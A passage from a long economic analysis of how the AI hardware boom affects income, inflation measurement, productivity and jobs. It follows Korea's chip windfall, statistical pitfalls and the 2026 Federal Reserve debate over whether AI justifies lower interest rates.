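| Q3 2025 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Q4 2025 | −0.1% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Q1 2026 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| Q2 2026 | 0.6% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Q3 2026 | 1.0% | 3.4% | −0.2% |

Over the first three quarters of 2026, Korea's real income grew by about 17%, its real GDP by about 3% and its private consumption by less than 1%. In the first quarter, income grew 9.4 percentage points faster than GDP year on year, the widest gap since the statistics began in 1960, according to Financial News (2026). Korea was also paying more for oil, which would normally have made income grow more slowly than GDP.

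A central bank that watched only real GDP would have missed most of this windfall, but treating it all as new demand would have led the bank to expect a consumer boom, which had not happened by September.

### A misleading measure of inflation

The GDP deflator, a price index in Korea's national accounts, could also badly mislead a central bank. It is nominal GDP (at current prices) divided by real GDP, and it covers everything the country produces, including goods that only foreigners buy. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 12.9% higher than a year earlier. According to Asia Business Daily's *BOK* (2026), Kim Hwayong of the Bank of Korea explained that export prices had risen 23.5%, while the prices of what Koreans bought had risen only 2.1%.

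Under the Taylor rule, with a natural rate of 2% and an output gap of zero, inflation of 12.9% implies a policy rate of about 20%, while inflation of 2.1% implies about 4%. No central bank would adopt the 20% rate, and the Bank of Korea's rate was 3% after increases in July and August. But the deflator is a standard statistic, and economists often use it to compare inflation between countries.

Nominal GDP has the same problem. In the second quarter it was 26.4% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth since 1979, according to Money Today. Kim pointed out that this will lower Korea's household and government debt relative to GDP. If household debt were 90% of GDP and stayed the same in won, a 26% rise in nominal GDP would lower the ratio to about 71%. Kim called the change good news, which is fair for the government, since it can collect more tax from chip makers. But a lower debt ratio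 is much weaker evidence that households can pay their mortgages, and the ratio would rise again if chip prices fell.

### Who receives the windfall

The effect on demand depends heavily on who gets the extra income. Aldasoro and colleagues report that five firms earned 43% of Korea's export income in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. Companies can hold on to profits for years, and may spend much of their investment on foreign machinery. Korean equipment investment rose 4.1% in the third quarter, according to Xinhua, partly because chip makers bought more production equipment, and imports of such machinery rose too.

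A Bank of Korea official quoted by Money Today said profits were also improving in chemicals, transport equipment, and wholesale and retail trade. But so much income still comes from so few firms that national totals are unusually sensitive to one industry. If the prices those five firms charge fell by 30%, Korea's export income would fall by about 13%, even if every other exporter earned as much as before.

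Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have also had sizeable terms-of-trade gains, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, who don't estimate each country's gain. The Asset, an Asian financial magazine, cites an estimate that higher prices accounted for two-thirds of the growth in Asian chip exports over two years, and larger volumes for one-third. Malaysia's and Singapore's gains are probably smaller relative to their exports than Korea's, because both import many of the chips and parts that they later export, and these imports also become more expensive when chip prices rise.

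In Taiwan it is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from higher prices. The Asset reports that shipments of wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, rose by 28% in the first quarter of 2026, while revenue in dollars rose by 40.6%, so revenue per wafer rose by about 10%. The article mentions both higher prices and a change in the mix of products. Real GDP should include any part of the increase that came from customers switching to more advanced chips, because Taiwan then produced more, but not any part that came from higher prices for the same chips, which is a terms-of-trade gain.

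### Countries that buy the equipment

Higher AI hardware prices have the opposite effect on importers. If the price of the servers in the American data centre rises by 30%, from $60 million to $78 million, investment in current dollars rises to $118 million and imports rise to $78 million, so the data centre still adds $40 million to GDP. The company has spent $18 million more for the same computing power. Measured investment looks stronger, but the country as a whole is poorer by most of that $18 million.

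The importer's GDP deflator doesn't reflect this increase, because the higher price appears in both investment and imports and cancels out. The deflator therefore overstated price pressure in Korea but would understate what American buyers are paying. An index of the prices residents pay for both domestic and imported goods avoids both errors.

*Online annex*, a supplement to the Bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, looks for such losses in 21 countries. It compares each country's 2023 score for digital infrastructure with the change in its terms of trade over the next two years. Countries with higher scores tended to have weaker terms of trade, which the researchers attribute partly to the cost of imported AI equipment.

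This evidence is weak. The chart shows a simple correlation and does not control for energy prices or exchange rates, which also affect the terms of trade. A score for 2023 also does not measure how much equipment a country bought afterwards. The data end in late 2025, when Korea's real income was still slightly below its real GDP, so they exclude the large price rises of 2026.

The United States both imports and exports AI goods, including chips, and it also exports oil and gas. *Import Prices Keep Rising, While Export Prices Pull Back*, from the US National Association of Manufacturers, reports that import prices excluding fuel rose by 4.2% in the year to June 2026, the most since June 2022. Prices of non-agricultural exports rose by 10.6%. The United States may therefore have lost from price changes on servers but gained from price changes across its trade as a whole.

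### When a better product costs more

Consumer price indices should measure the cost of the same goods over time. When a new model replaces an old one, statisticians estimate what the improvement is worth and subtract it from the price increase. In the 1990s this adjustment made measured computer prices fall steeply, because each year's machines were much faster.

One common way to adjust prices for quality is to value an improvement at the retail price of the extra component. This works poorly when that price changes sharply. The price of a popular memory kit, for example, had almost quadrupled by mid-2026, from $110 to $415. Suppose a $1,300 laptop with one more of these kits replaces a $1,000 model. The laptop's quality-adjusted price rises 19% if the extra memory is valued at the old price, but falls 11.5% if it is valued at the new one.

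The effect on overall inflation is the error multiplied by the product's share of consumer spending. If such laptops made up 0.5% of spending, the choice between the two memory prices would change inflation by about 0.15 percentage points. This is an extreme case, since most new models differ much less from the old ones.

A 30% price rise for software and computer accessories adds about 0.3 points to the PCE index, and this is the largest plausible error for software. If customers think the new AI features are worth half the increase, the error is 0.15 points. These errors are small compared with overall inflation but as large as AI's whole direct effect on core PCE inflation in the Goldman Sachs estimates.

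Errors in measuring the prices of data-centre chips distort investment and GDP figures rather than consumer prices, because the chips are not consumer goods. Suppose a new AI chip costs 50% more than the old one and does twice as much work. The price of a given amount of computing has fallen by 25%, and a company that replaces its old chips one for one has doubled its real investment. A statistician who only counted chips would record a 50% price rise and no real growth. Carpinelli and colleagues note that these prices are hard to collect, partly because buyers sign confidential long-term contracts.

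If statisticians make the same mistake for investment and imports, it mostly cancels out in GDP. But they may use a different price index for each. If the investment index shows server prices falling by 10% and the import index shows no change, the $60 million of servers becomes nearly $67 million of real investment and $60 million of real imports. The accounts then show almost $7 million of American production that never took place.

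### Share prices in the inflation figures

The PCE index also includes the fees households pay investment managers. Managers usually charge a percentage of the portfolio, so fees rise with share prices. A 1% annual fee on a $100,000 portfolio is $1,000. If the portfolio grows to $120,000, the fee rises to $1,200 for the same service, and statisticians record a price increase of up to 20%.

Portfolio management fees make up very roughly 1.5% of the PCE basket. If share prices rise by 20% and a typical client keeps 60% of the portfolio in shares, the average fee rises by about 12%, which adds just under 0.2 percentage points to PCE inflation. AI accounts for only part of the stock market's rise, so its contribution would be smaller. Competition between managers also pushes down the percentages they charge. The consumer price index excludes these fees, which is one reason the two inflation measures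 can differ.

This effect would add to the direct effect of AI on prices that Goldman estimated. It may also help explain why prices were rising faster for core services other than housing, as Federal Reserve staff found in July. That group includes the fees, but it also includes health care, restaurants and much else, and the minutes don't mention fees as a cause.

It is debatable whether a central bank should respond to such an increase in fees. Clients pay more, but the fee is the same share of the portfolio as before, and a higher policy rate would reduce it mainly by lowering share prices. If the AI boom ended in a crash, fees would fall and core inflation would appear to improve for a reason that had little to do with the cost of living.

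### What better statistics can fix

Some of these problems are fairly simple to fix. Statistical offices can match imports to investment product by product, as Carpinelli and colleagues did for the technology sector, and publish the net contribution to growth. Asia Business Daily reports that Kim advises looking at nominal GDP and real GDI alongside real GDP when trade prices are changing fast. Most rich countries already have price indices for domestic spending, and economists can quickly recalculate core PCE inflation without portfolio fees.

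Quality adjustment is more difficult, but cloud companies publish hourly rental prices for AI chips, so statisticians could track the price of a standard amount of computing. The published rates are list prices, though, and confidential contracts may be much cheaper. The Fed now has task forces on economic data and on measuring inflation, but new methods take time to develop. In the 1990s, the US government began to count software as investment only about four years after productivity growth had picked up.

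Even perfect national accounts would cover only what people have already produced, bought and earned, so they could not show whether chip prices will stay high or when Korean companies and their shareholders will spend their windfall. In July, Federal Reserve staff reported that share prices in Korea and Taiwan had fallen notably because investors worried about the value of chip companies, even though Korean incomes were still growing fast.

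In late November the Bank of Korea estimated that chip-related income in 2026 was about 576 trillion won above its historical trend, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Korea Ties Excess Semiconductor Value-Added Income to 2027 Demand* (2026). That is very roughly a fifth of the country's annual GDP. The bank expects this income to start supporting domestic demand in 2027, but it has struggled to forecast the economy accurately in 2026. In August, with the third quarter already half over, it predicted growth of 0.3% for the quarter, but the economy grew by 1%.

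## What the data show so far about productivity and jobs

Korea's chip windfall comes from selling AI hardware. The case for disinflation depends on whether the buyers use that hardware to produce more, because only then would supply catch up with the demand from data centres and rising share prices. By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI speeds up many tasks and some evidence that it makes firms more productive, but very little that it had changed a whole economy's growth rate.

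### From faster tasks to a more productive economy

Experiments on single tasks usually find large gains. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of 10% to 65% in work such as coding, consulting and professional writing. Junior software developers gained 21% to 67% and senior developers 7% to 26%.

The effect on a whole economy is much smaller because AI does not touch most work. Economists often approximate it with a result called Hulten's theorem:

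$$\Delta \text{TFP} \approx s \times c$$

where

- $s$ is the value of the tasks that firms do with AI, as a share of GDP;
- $c$ is the average fall in the cost of those tasks.

If AI takes on tasks worth 5% of GDP and makes them 15% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.75%. Over ten years that is less than 0.08 percentage points a year, close to the 0.07 that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated for the United States. If the tasks are worth 30% of GDP and become 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 6%, or about 0.6 points a year. The gap comes mainly from the share of the economy AI affects, which is six times as large in the second case, while the cost saving per task is only a third larger. Gambacorta and colleagues likewise attribute the higher published estimates partly to higher estimates of industries' exposure to AI.

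In the Bulletin's online annex, Aldasoro and colleagues collect six estimates, with a median of 0.48 points a year. Acemoglu's is the lowest, and the one by Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs is apparently the highest. Estimates by Aghion and Bunel for the United States, by Bergeaud for the euro area and by an OECD team for the United States range from 0.3 to 0.9. The sixth comes from a second OECD paper, on the G7 countries. The annex seems to list the estimates in descending order. If so, the median is the midpoint between the estimates in the two OECD papers, which have several authors in common. Some of the six estimates are more than ten times as high as others, so the median does not represent a consensus.

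The formula covers only existing tasks, so it misses any gains from new products or discoveries that AI makes possible. Researchers who include a continuing stream of innovations get higher estimates. Most of the experiments tested chatbots and coding assistants that were much weaker than the AI systems of late 2026, so the lowest estimates may be out of date.

Other things could make the gains smaller. An employee who finishes a report in half the time adds to output only if they have other useful work to do. If AI doubles what an accountant can handle but clients want only slightly more accounting, some accountants will end up in jobs that AI barely speeds up, such as caring for the elderly. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described this shift of workers into jobs where productivity grows slowly. Firms also take time to adopt AI, and those that use it well have to win customers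 and staff from those that don't.

### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can even seem to fall at first, because firms have to reorganise before a new technology is much use to them, and national accounts mostly don't count that reorganisation as investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed this theory, called the "productivity J-curve", in 2021, and Aldasoro and colleagues mention it in a footnote.

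Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a year.

1. In the first year, five of them stop making the product and instead clean up data, train colleagues and redesign the work. Output falls to 95. Hours are unchanged, so measured productivity falls by 5%, although the five have built something of value.
2. Two years later, all 100 are back in production and the new methods let them make 110 units. Measured productivity has risen by 16% from its low point, although the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started.

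Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are building these hidden assets and overstate it when the assets start to raise output, a pattern that looks like a J on a chart.

The theory fits Greenspan's story about factories and electric motors, but it is hard to use in real time. It predicts that a useful technology will at first show the same weak productivity growth as one that does not work, so disappointing growth is not evidence of a boom to come.

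The dip could also have a real effect on inflation. In the first year, the firm pays 100 people but has only 95 units to sell. If many firms did this at once, households would have as much money as before but fewer goods to buy, which would push prices up.

### US productivity up to late 2026

Output per hour in US non-farm business rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. About three years of the period since 2019 came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The average since 1947 is also 2.2%, so productivity growth has recovered from a weak period but has not yet exceeded its long-run average.

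Annual growth was fastest in 2024, at 3.2%, and slowed to 2.3% in 2025 even though more firms were using AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (March 2026) splits growth in those two years into its sources. Its totals differ a little because it uses a slightly narrower definition of business and data from before the latest revisions.

| Percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
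| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A more experienced or better-educated workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Growth in output per hour | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A company that buys servers gives its staff more capital to work with, so output per hour can rise even if nobody has found a better way of working. This also adds to supply, but the investment adds to demand first. Better technology should show up in total factor productivity, whose growth nearly halved in 2025.

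One year's slowdown doesn't say much about AI, because TFP growth is very erratic. It was 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022 and 1.6% in 2023, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to detect a gain of the size economists expect. Suppose TFP growth typically strays from its trend by one percentage point a year, which is calmer than it has been recently. Averaging over $n$ years reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{n}$ points. For a gain of 0.5 points to be twice as large as the noise,

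$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1}{0.5}\right)^{2} = 16 \text{ years}$$

Central banks cannot wait that long, so they have to look for earlier signs in firms and industries, or rely on judgement as Greenspan did.

Revisions are a further problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later at 2.1%. It also cut its 2025 figure for non-financial corporations from 2.9% to 2.1%, while raising the one for non-farm business as a whole from 2.1% to 2.3%. In 1996 Greenspan used data on corporations as a check on the official productivity figures. Before the revision, corporations again appeared to be doing much better than business as a whole, which could have suggested hidden productivity gains in 2025. That gap has disappeared. The next revision is due on 8 December.

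### Why a sales boom raises measured productivity

Suppose a café has two staff and serves 20 customers an hour. A new office opens next door, and the same two people now serve 30. Output per hour has risen 50% with no change in technology.

Many businesses work this way. Hiring and training cost money, so firms keep some spare staff when sales are slow and make fuller use of them when sales pick up. Machines and shops also stand partly idle in slow periods. Roughly,

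$$\text{measured TFP growth} = \text{growth in technology} + \text{growth in utilisation}$$

where utilisation is how intensively firms use the people and equipment they already have. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the level of output, the use of capacity and workers' effort among the influences on productivity. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours worked at only 0.1%. Better technology could have caused that, but so could busier staff.

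The difference matters for interest rates. Better technology raises potential output, while higher utilisation means actual output has risen relative to potential, which is a reason to expect more inflation.

The San Francisco Fed's estimate of TFP, which tries to remove changes in utilisation, grew by 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Taken literally, this means technology added almost nothing to US output over that year. But the adjustment is uncertain because economists cannot observe effort directly, and the figure predates the faster growth of the following two quarters.

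AI may itself be affecting utilisation. At the Federal Reserve's July meeting, several policymakers thought that uncertainty about AI and expected productivity gains were keeping both hiring and firing low. A firm that delays hiring because it expects software to do the job next year has to serve its customers with its existing staff. Its measured productivity rises before AI has done any of the work, and the gain disappears if the software falls short and the firm has to hire after all.

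### Jobs in AI-exposed industries

AI can reduce employment by taking over tasks, or increase it by making firms more productive and leading them to expand. Pension Policy International's *AI and the US labour market* suggests that any effect should appear in the United States before it does in other large economies, because the country has many early adopters and a fairly flexible labour market.

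Aldasoro and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing US sectors. In simplified form, they estimated

$$\Delta E_s = \alpha + \beta X_s + \gamma \ln E_s + \varepsilon_s$$

where

- $\Delta E_s$ is the growth of employment in sector $s$;
- $X_s$ is the sector's exposure to AI, which they measure by the share of data scientists in its workforce in the third quarter of 2024;
- $E_s$ is its employment in that quarter, to allow for differences in size;
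- $\varepsilon_s$ is everything else that affects employment;
- $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are numbers estimated from the data, and $\beta$ measures the link with AI.

They report that between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in sectors with high AI exposure than in those with low exposure, a modest difference of about 0.4 points a year.

AI probably did not cause all of it. Data scientists are common in technology and finance, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced a sharp rise in interest rates. The equation adjusts for a sector's size but not for the pandemic hiring or the rise in rates. The measure may also miss the places where AI replaces people most directly. A call centre that uses AI to answer the phone may employ no data scientists, yet Aldasoro and colleagues list call centres among the places where early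 signs of displacement have appeared.

Another problem is that the researchers measured exposure halfway through the period. Suppose a sector has 1,000 employees, of whom ten are data scientists, and it cuts 100 other jobs in the first year for reasons unrelated to AI. Its exposure rises from 1% to 1.1%. Job cuts like these would create a link between exposure and weak employment even if AI had no effect. The distortion is probably small for most sectors, but the result is small too. Measuring exposure before 2023 would have avoided this problem.

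The BIS annual report uses the same kind of regression and finds that productivity rose faster in the exposed sectors, as one would expect if AI were helping. But productivity is output divided by labour, so it could also have risen without AI. If technology firms let go of people they had hired in 2021 and did not need, employment would fall and productivity would rise.

### Comparisons between countries

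Aldasoro and colleagues also compare countries by their score on the IMF's AI preparedness index. Between 2023 and 2025, unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points in countries with high scores and did not change in those with low scores.

The index gives equal weight to four things: digital networks, workers' skills and labour policies, innovation and links with the world economy, and the quality of regulation and ethical safeguards. It doesn't measure how much anyone uses AI. Rich countries tend to score higher on all four, so comparing high and low scores largely means comparing richer countries with poorer ones. Many rich countries had unusually low unemployment in 2023, soon after their central banks had raised interest rates steeply to fight inflation, so unemployment would probably have risen in many of them even without AI.

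The United States has one of the highest scores but doesn't fit the theory well. Its unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026 and had barely changed in two years, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes. Several policymakers said the widespread layoffs people feared had not happened. A few thought AI had displaced some workers but the build-out had created jobs for others, so the net effect was limited. However, the job-finding rate was low, so AI could be making it harder for unemployed people to find work even if it isn't causing many layoffs.

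The annex also shows that labour productivity grew faster between late 2023 and late 2025 in countries with higher scores. The chart covers 19 countries and does not adjust for other factors, such as energy prices or how far each economy had recovered from earlier shocks.

The annex's estimates of short-term growth are based on a more careful study, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025). It combines each country's preparedness for AI with each industry's exposure to it. In effect, this tests whether exposed industries such as finance outgrew less exposed ones such as farming by a wider margin in well-prepared countries than in badly prepared ones. This is better than comparing whole countries, because a national boom or slump tends to affect both kinds of industry.

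Using this approach, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI preparedness added an average of 0.42 percentage points to growth in advanced economies and 0.24 points in emerging ones, relative to Cambodia, which has the lowest score in the sample. In February, Gambacorta and colleagues gave higher averages of 0.6 and 0.45 points, based on the same research.

The main reason to doubt the result is that the study measures growth between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and few firms had reorganised around it. Finance and education may have grown faster in rich countries that year for other reasons, such as the recovery from the pandemic. The researchers also assume that each industry is as exposed everywhere as it is in the United States, although a bank in a poor country may do much more of its work on paper than an American one.

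### Job vacancies and the natural rate of unemployment

If AI creates jobs that the unemployed lack the skills to do, vacancies stay open while people remain out of work. The natural rate of unemployment then rises, and a central bank that doesn't notice will overestimate how much spare labour firms can use.

Economists use the Beveridge curve, which plots vacancies against unemployment, to study how well people are matched to jobs. Aldasoro and colleagues find a steeper curve in seven countries with high AI preparedness (AIPI) scores than in seven with low scores. In the Bulletin, they present this as consistent with AI making it harder to match people to jobs. In the annex, however, they link weaker matching to low AI preparedness and a flatter curve, which is hard to reconcile with the Bulletin's interpretation. A steep curve also doesn't by itself mean that matching has got worse. An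 outward shift, with more vacancies at any given rate of unemployment, would be a clearer sign.

### What executives expect and what has happened

The Bulletin reports that nearly 80% of firms indicated plans to automate more of their production and replace more labour in recent earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors. But the labels on its chart stop at 60%, which suggests a lower figure. An earlier version of the chart in the BIS annual report has the same scale, and the text there says only that "more firms" intend to automate. The Bulletin's chart draws on an unpublished study, so it is hard to tell whether the 80% is a mistake or refers to a different group, such as firms that discussed AI.

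The chart also includes companies that may have no firm plan to cut labour. A language model sorted the transcripts, and a company qualifies if it mentions an "actual or potential" reduction in labour due to AI or automation. This could include a company whose executive tells investors that AI might save on staff one day, even if the company hasn't budgeted for it.

The St. Louis Fed study analysed about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 US companies between 2000 and 2025. By the end of 2025, about 15% of sentences about productivity also mentioned AI. Roughly 95% of the sentences that mentioned both were about future gains, compared with about three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. Executives have a reason to sound optimistic to investors, so these transcripts are better evidence of what firms want shareholders to expect than of what AI has done.

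Surveys are more useful because firms report results directly. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) covers almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms use AI, yet over 80% report no effect from it on employment or productivity in the past three years. The executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Estimates of business use depend heavily on the sample and the question. The US Census Bureau, whose survey includes many very small firms, found that about a quarter of businesses use AI, according to figures Fortune reported in December 2026.

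The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The productivity gain is just under half a point a year, about the same as the Bulletin's median, although the executives' figure is for output per worker rather than TFP. The two estimates are close even though the executives judged their own firms and the economists added up effects on individual tasks. About half of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people. If the executives are right, AI will increase supply by less than the productivity figure suggests, unless the people they don't hire find work elsewhere.

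Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found productivity gains that varied by sector. This need not contradict the larger survey. For example, if 80% of firms gain nothing and the rest gain 5%, the average gain is 1%.

Surveys cannot easily separate the effects of AI from those of the business cycle, because firms that are doing well can afford more AI. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues tried to solve this in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, using data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They used the adoption rate among similar American firms in place of each EU firm's own decision to adopt AI. A good year at an Italian manufacturer doesn't lead similar American firms to buy AI, so this removes much of the effect of success on adoption. They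 found that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4%.

This is probably the best evidence so far that AI, and not just strong sales, makes firms more productive. The estimate could still be wrong if a worldwide boom in an industry led American firms to buy AI and also made European firms busier. The 4% is also a one-off rise in the level of productivity. If firms that produce 30% of an economy's output adopted AI over three years, and nothing else changed, national productivity growth would be about 0.4 percentage points a year higher during those years and then return to its old rate.

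### Pay and the labour share

US employees received 53% of non-farm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share in Bureau of Labor Statistics records, which begin in 1947. Automation could be part of the reason, but the share had been falling, with interruptions, since about 2000. Tariffs probably reduced the share too, because customs duties count towards the value of output but go to the government.

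Hourly pay rose by 4.5% over the year and productivity by 2.1%, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 2.4%. The labour share fell, which means that the value of each unit rose by more than that. Greenspan doubted the official productivity figures in 1996 because the markup was shrinking while profit margins were healthy. In 2026 the markup is growing, so there is no similar sign that the figures understate productivity. Even if AI reduces firms' labour costs, inflation will slow only to the extent that firms pass the savings on to customers.

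## November 2025 to July 2026: does AI justify lower interest rates?

If AI is about to make firms much more productive, a central bank that waits for official figures to confirm it may keep interest rates too high. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair on 22 May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), had been making this argument for months by then. Many economists replied that AI was a poor reason to cut rates, and some thought it was a reason to raise them. The dispute was still going on when the Bulletin came out on 28 July.

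### What Warsh argued before taking office

In *The Federal Reserve’s Broken Leadership*, a Wall Street Journal article, Warsh (2025) called AI "a significant disinflationary force" that would raise productivity and pay. He wanted the Fed to drop its forecast of weak growth and above-target inflation. He argued that inflation comes from a government that spends and prints too much money, not from fast growth or high wages.

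Warsh didn't spell out how AI would lower inflation, but the economist Milton Friedman, whom he quotes in the article, worked with a simple relationship that fits the argument:

$$\pi \approx m + v - g$$

where

- $\pi$ is inflation;
- $m$ is growth in the amount of money;
- $v$ is growth in the number of times people spend each dollar in a year;
- $g$ is growth in real output.

Suppose money grows by 5% a year and $v$ is zero. If output grows by 2%, inflation is 3%. If AI raises output growth to 3% and money growth stays at 5%, inflation falls to 2%. But a cut in the policy rate encourages borrowing, which tends to create money. If money growth rose to 6%, inflation would be back at 3%. So AI leaves room for a cut only if inflation would otherwise fall below the target.

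The article's explicit case for lower rates depends more on the Fed's balance sheet than on AI. The balance sheet includes a huge portfolio of bonds, bought mostly in crises. Buying bonds holds down long-term interest rates, so selling them or letting them mature without replacement should push those rates up. Warsh proposed shrinking the portfolio and using the room this created to lower the policy rate, which he thinks would help households and small firms. That could be a reasonable trade-off with or without AI. MarketWatch's *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (2026) describes his case for cuts as based largely on an AI boom, which fits his later statements better than this article.

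In January 2026, he told the financial-technology executive Sadi Khan that AI could be "structurally disinflationary", according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026). He expected the best companies to achieve remarkable things within a year, but thought the gains would take longer to spread and might not show up in the statistics. Central bankers would therefore have to rely partly on anecdotes and "make a bet". His model was Greenspan, who had asked colleagues to be patient during the internet boom. Market Realist dates this example to 1993–94, but Greenspan urged patience in 1996, and in February 1994 the Fed had begun a series of rate increases totalling three percentage points.

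### The confirmation hearing

Warsh was more careful under oath on 21 April. Republican Senator John Kennedy summarised the argument as he had heard it, which was that AI makes workers so productive that companies don't need to raise prices, so inflation isn't a problem and the Fed can cut rates. He asked whether Warsh really believed that. Warsh said no, that was not how he would describe it. The full exchange is in Rev's transcript, *Warsh Confirmation Hearing*.

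Later in the hearing, he guessed that building data centres would add a few tenths of 1% to demand, and said the increase in what the economy could produce might be considerably bigger. Semafor's *Senators question Warsh’s case for rate cuts* (2026) reported this answer as doubling down, but left out his next remark, that the Fed could not bank on it.

Even if Warsh is right about the size of AI's effects on supply and demand, AI could still be inflationary for a while because of their timing. Suppose investment raises demand by 0.3% immediately, while AI raises potential output by 0.1% a year. After ten years, the effect on supply is more than three times the effect on demand. For the first two years, though, demand has risen more than supply, and cutting rates at the start would add to the excess demand.

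Warsh's best reply is that monetary policy is slow too. He told the hearing that a decision might take six, nine or twelve months to reach the real economy, so the Fed has to make informed guesses and correct them quickly when they are wrong. If large gains from AI were a year away, it would make sense to allow for them now, but the lag in monetary policy isn't evidence that they are that close.

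Senators also questioned Warsh's motives. President Trump had said he wanted much lower rates. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, noted that Warsh had worried about inflation after the 2008 crisis, when unemployment was very high, but now favoured lower rates with inflation above target. Van Hollen also cited a Financial Times report that economists rejected the AI case for cuts. Warsh answered that his opinions change when the facts change, and testified that the president had never asked him to commit to a cut.

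### What Warsh said as chair

After taking office, Warsh still expected AI to expand supply eventually, but he stopped presenting it as a reason for lower rates.

Warsh's first big international appearance was at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, which ended on 1 July. AI came up in nearly every discussion at the forum, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). *Warsh says inflation risks are down, vows price stability* (Curran and Saraiva, 2026) reports that he thought it was too soon to judge whether AI investment was causing broad inflation. Business surveys had mostly found little effect from AI, but he predicted that they would find "quite the opposite" within six months, or by about New Year 2027. This was a bold forecast, because over 80% of firms in the largest international survey had reported no effect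 on productivity or employment in three years.

Most policymakers at Sintra thought it risky to cut rates based on productivity gains that had not arrived, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026). Warsh refused to give any guidance on rates, but said that anyone who expected the Fed to be comfortable with inflation above 2% would be disappointed, Semafor reported.

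Two weeks later, Warsh (2026), in *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress*, told the House that investment in high-tech equipment had grown by nearly 25% in a year but that nobody knew how much the economy would gain from it. He also described the recent strength in productivity as "predating gains from AI adoption". This is a significant concession, because strong productivity would otherwise be the most obvious evidence for his earlier view.

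The next day, a senator asked Warsh about inflation. According to Axios' *Warsh* (2026), he said AI would probably raise measured prices over the following twelve months, but that a one-time change in prices was not necessarily inflationary, because supply would respond.

The distinction between a one-time price rise and continuing inflation is standard. If memory chips become 50% more expensive and stay at that price, they raise the inflation rate for a year and then stop affecting it. A central bank that raised interest rates in response would be restraining the economy just as the effect disappeared. Warsh had told senators in April that he preferred "trimmed" measures of inflation, which leave out the items with the largest price rises and falls, and that these showed a favourable trend.

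Applying this to AI is difficult for two reasons. First, it works in both directions. If AI cuts firms' costs by 5% and has no further effect, the resulting fall in prices is also a one-time change, and so a weak reason for cutting rates. AI has to keep lowering costs year after year to produce lasting disinflation. Second, several one-time price increases had come in a row, from tariffs in 2025, oil in March 2026 and then memory chips. Households and firms that have seen inflation above target for five years may start to expect it to continue, and set pay and prices accordingly.

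### Looking for early signs

Mary Daly, head of the San Francisco Fed, suggested a middle course between betting on AI and waiting for the official figures. In her February speech, she compared AI with electricity, which took nearly a century from Michael Faraday's experiments around 1830 to raise productivity. The comparison doesn't imply that AI needs another century, because researchers began work on it in the 1940s and 1950s, about 70 years before ChatGPT appeared.

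Daly looks at whether firms are reorganising around AI or merely using it. Some lenders use AI to check the documents in a loan application, which saves time and money but leaves the rest of the process unchanged. She likens this to putting an electric motor in a factory designed for steam. In the 1990s, by contrast, her colleagues visited firms and found managers asking how to redesign their factories and business processes around computers. In more ordinary examples, shops held less stock and haulage companies used satellite navigation to avoid driving empty lorries.

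She concludes that the Fed should examine detailed data as well as national totals, try to explain inconsistencies between them, and talk to businesses, which experiment long before the results reach the statistics. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much evidence policymakers need. Managers who have just spent heavily on AI also have a reason to describe it as a success. Greenspan could check what he heard against figures on pay, prices and profits, but the 2026 figures didn't provide similar support.

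Daly said the 1990s were not a playbook, and she didn't say whether AI should lead to higher or lower rates. In a note to the speech, she also gave deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices as reasons for that decade's success.

### Why an AI boom could call for higher rates

Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, has argued that stronger productivity could raise the neutral rate of interest (r\*), according to Market Realist. Kohn and Broaddus made the same argument to the FOMC in the late 1990s, reasoning that spending rises before the extra output arrives.

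Under the Taylor rule, if AI raises r\* by half a percentage point, the prescribed policy rate also rises by half a point. To justify a cut, AI would also have to lower inflation by more than a third of a point or make the output gap more negative by more than a full point.

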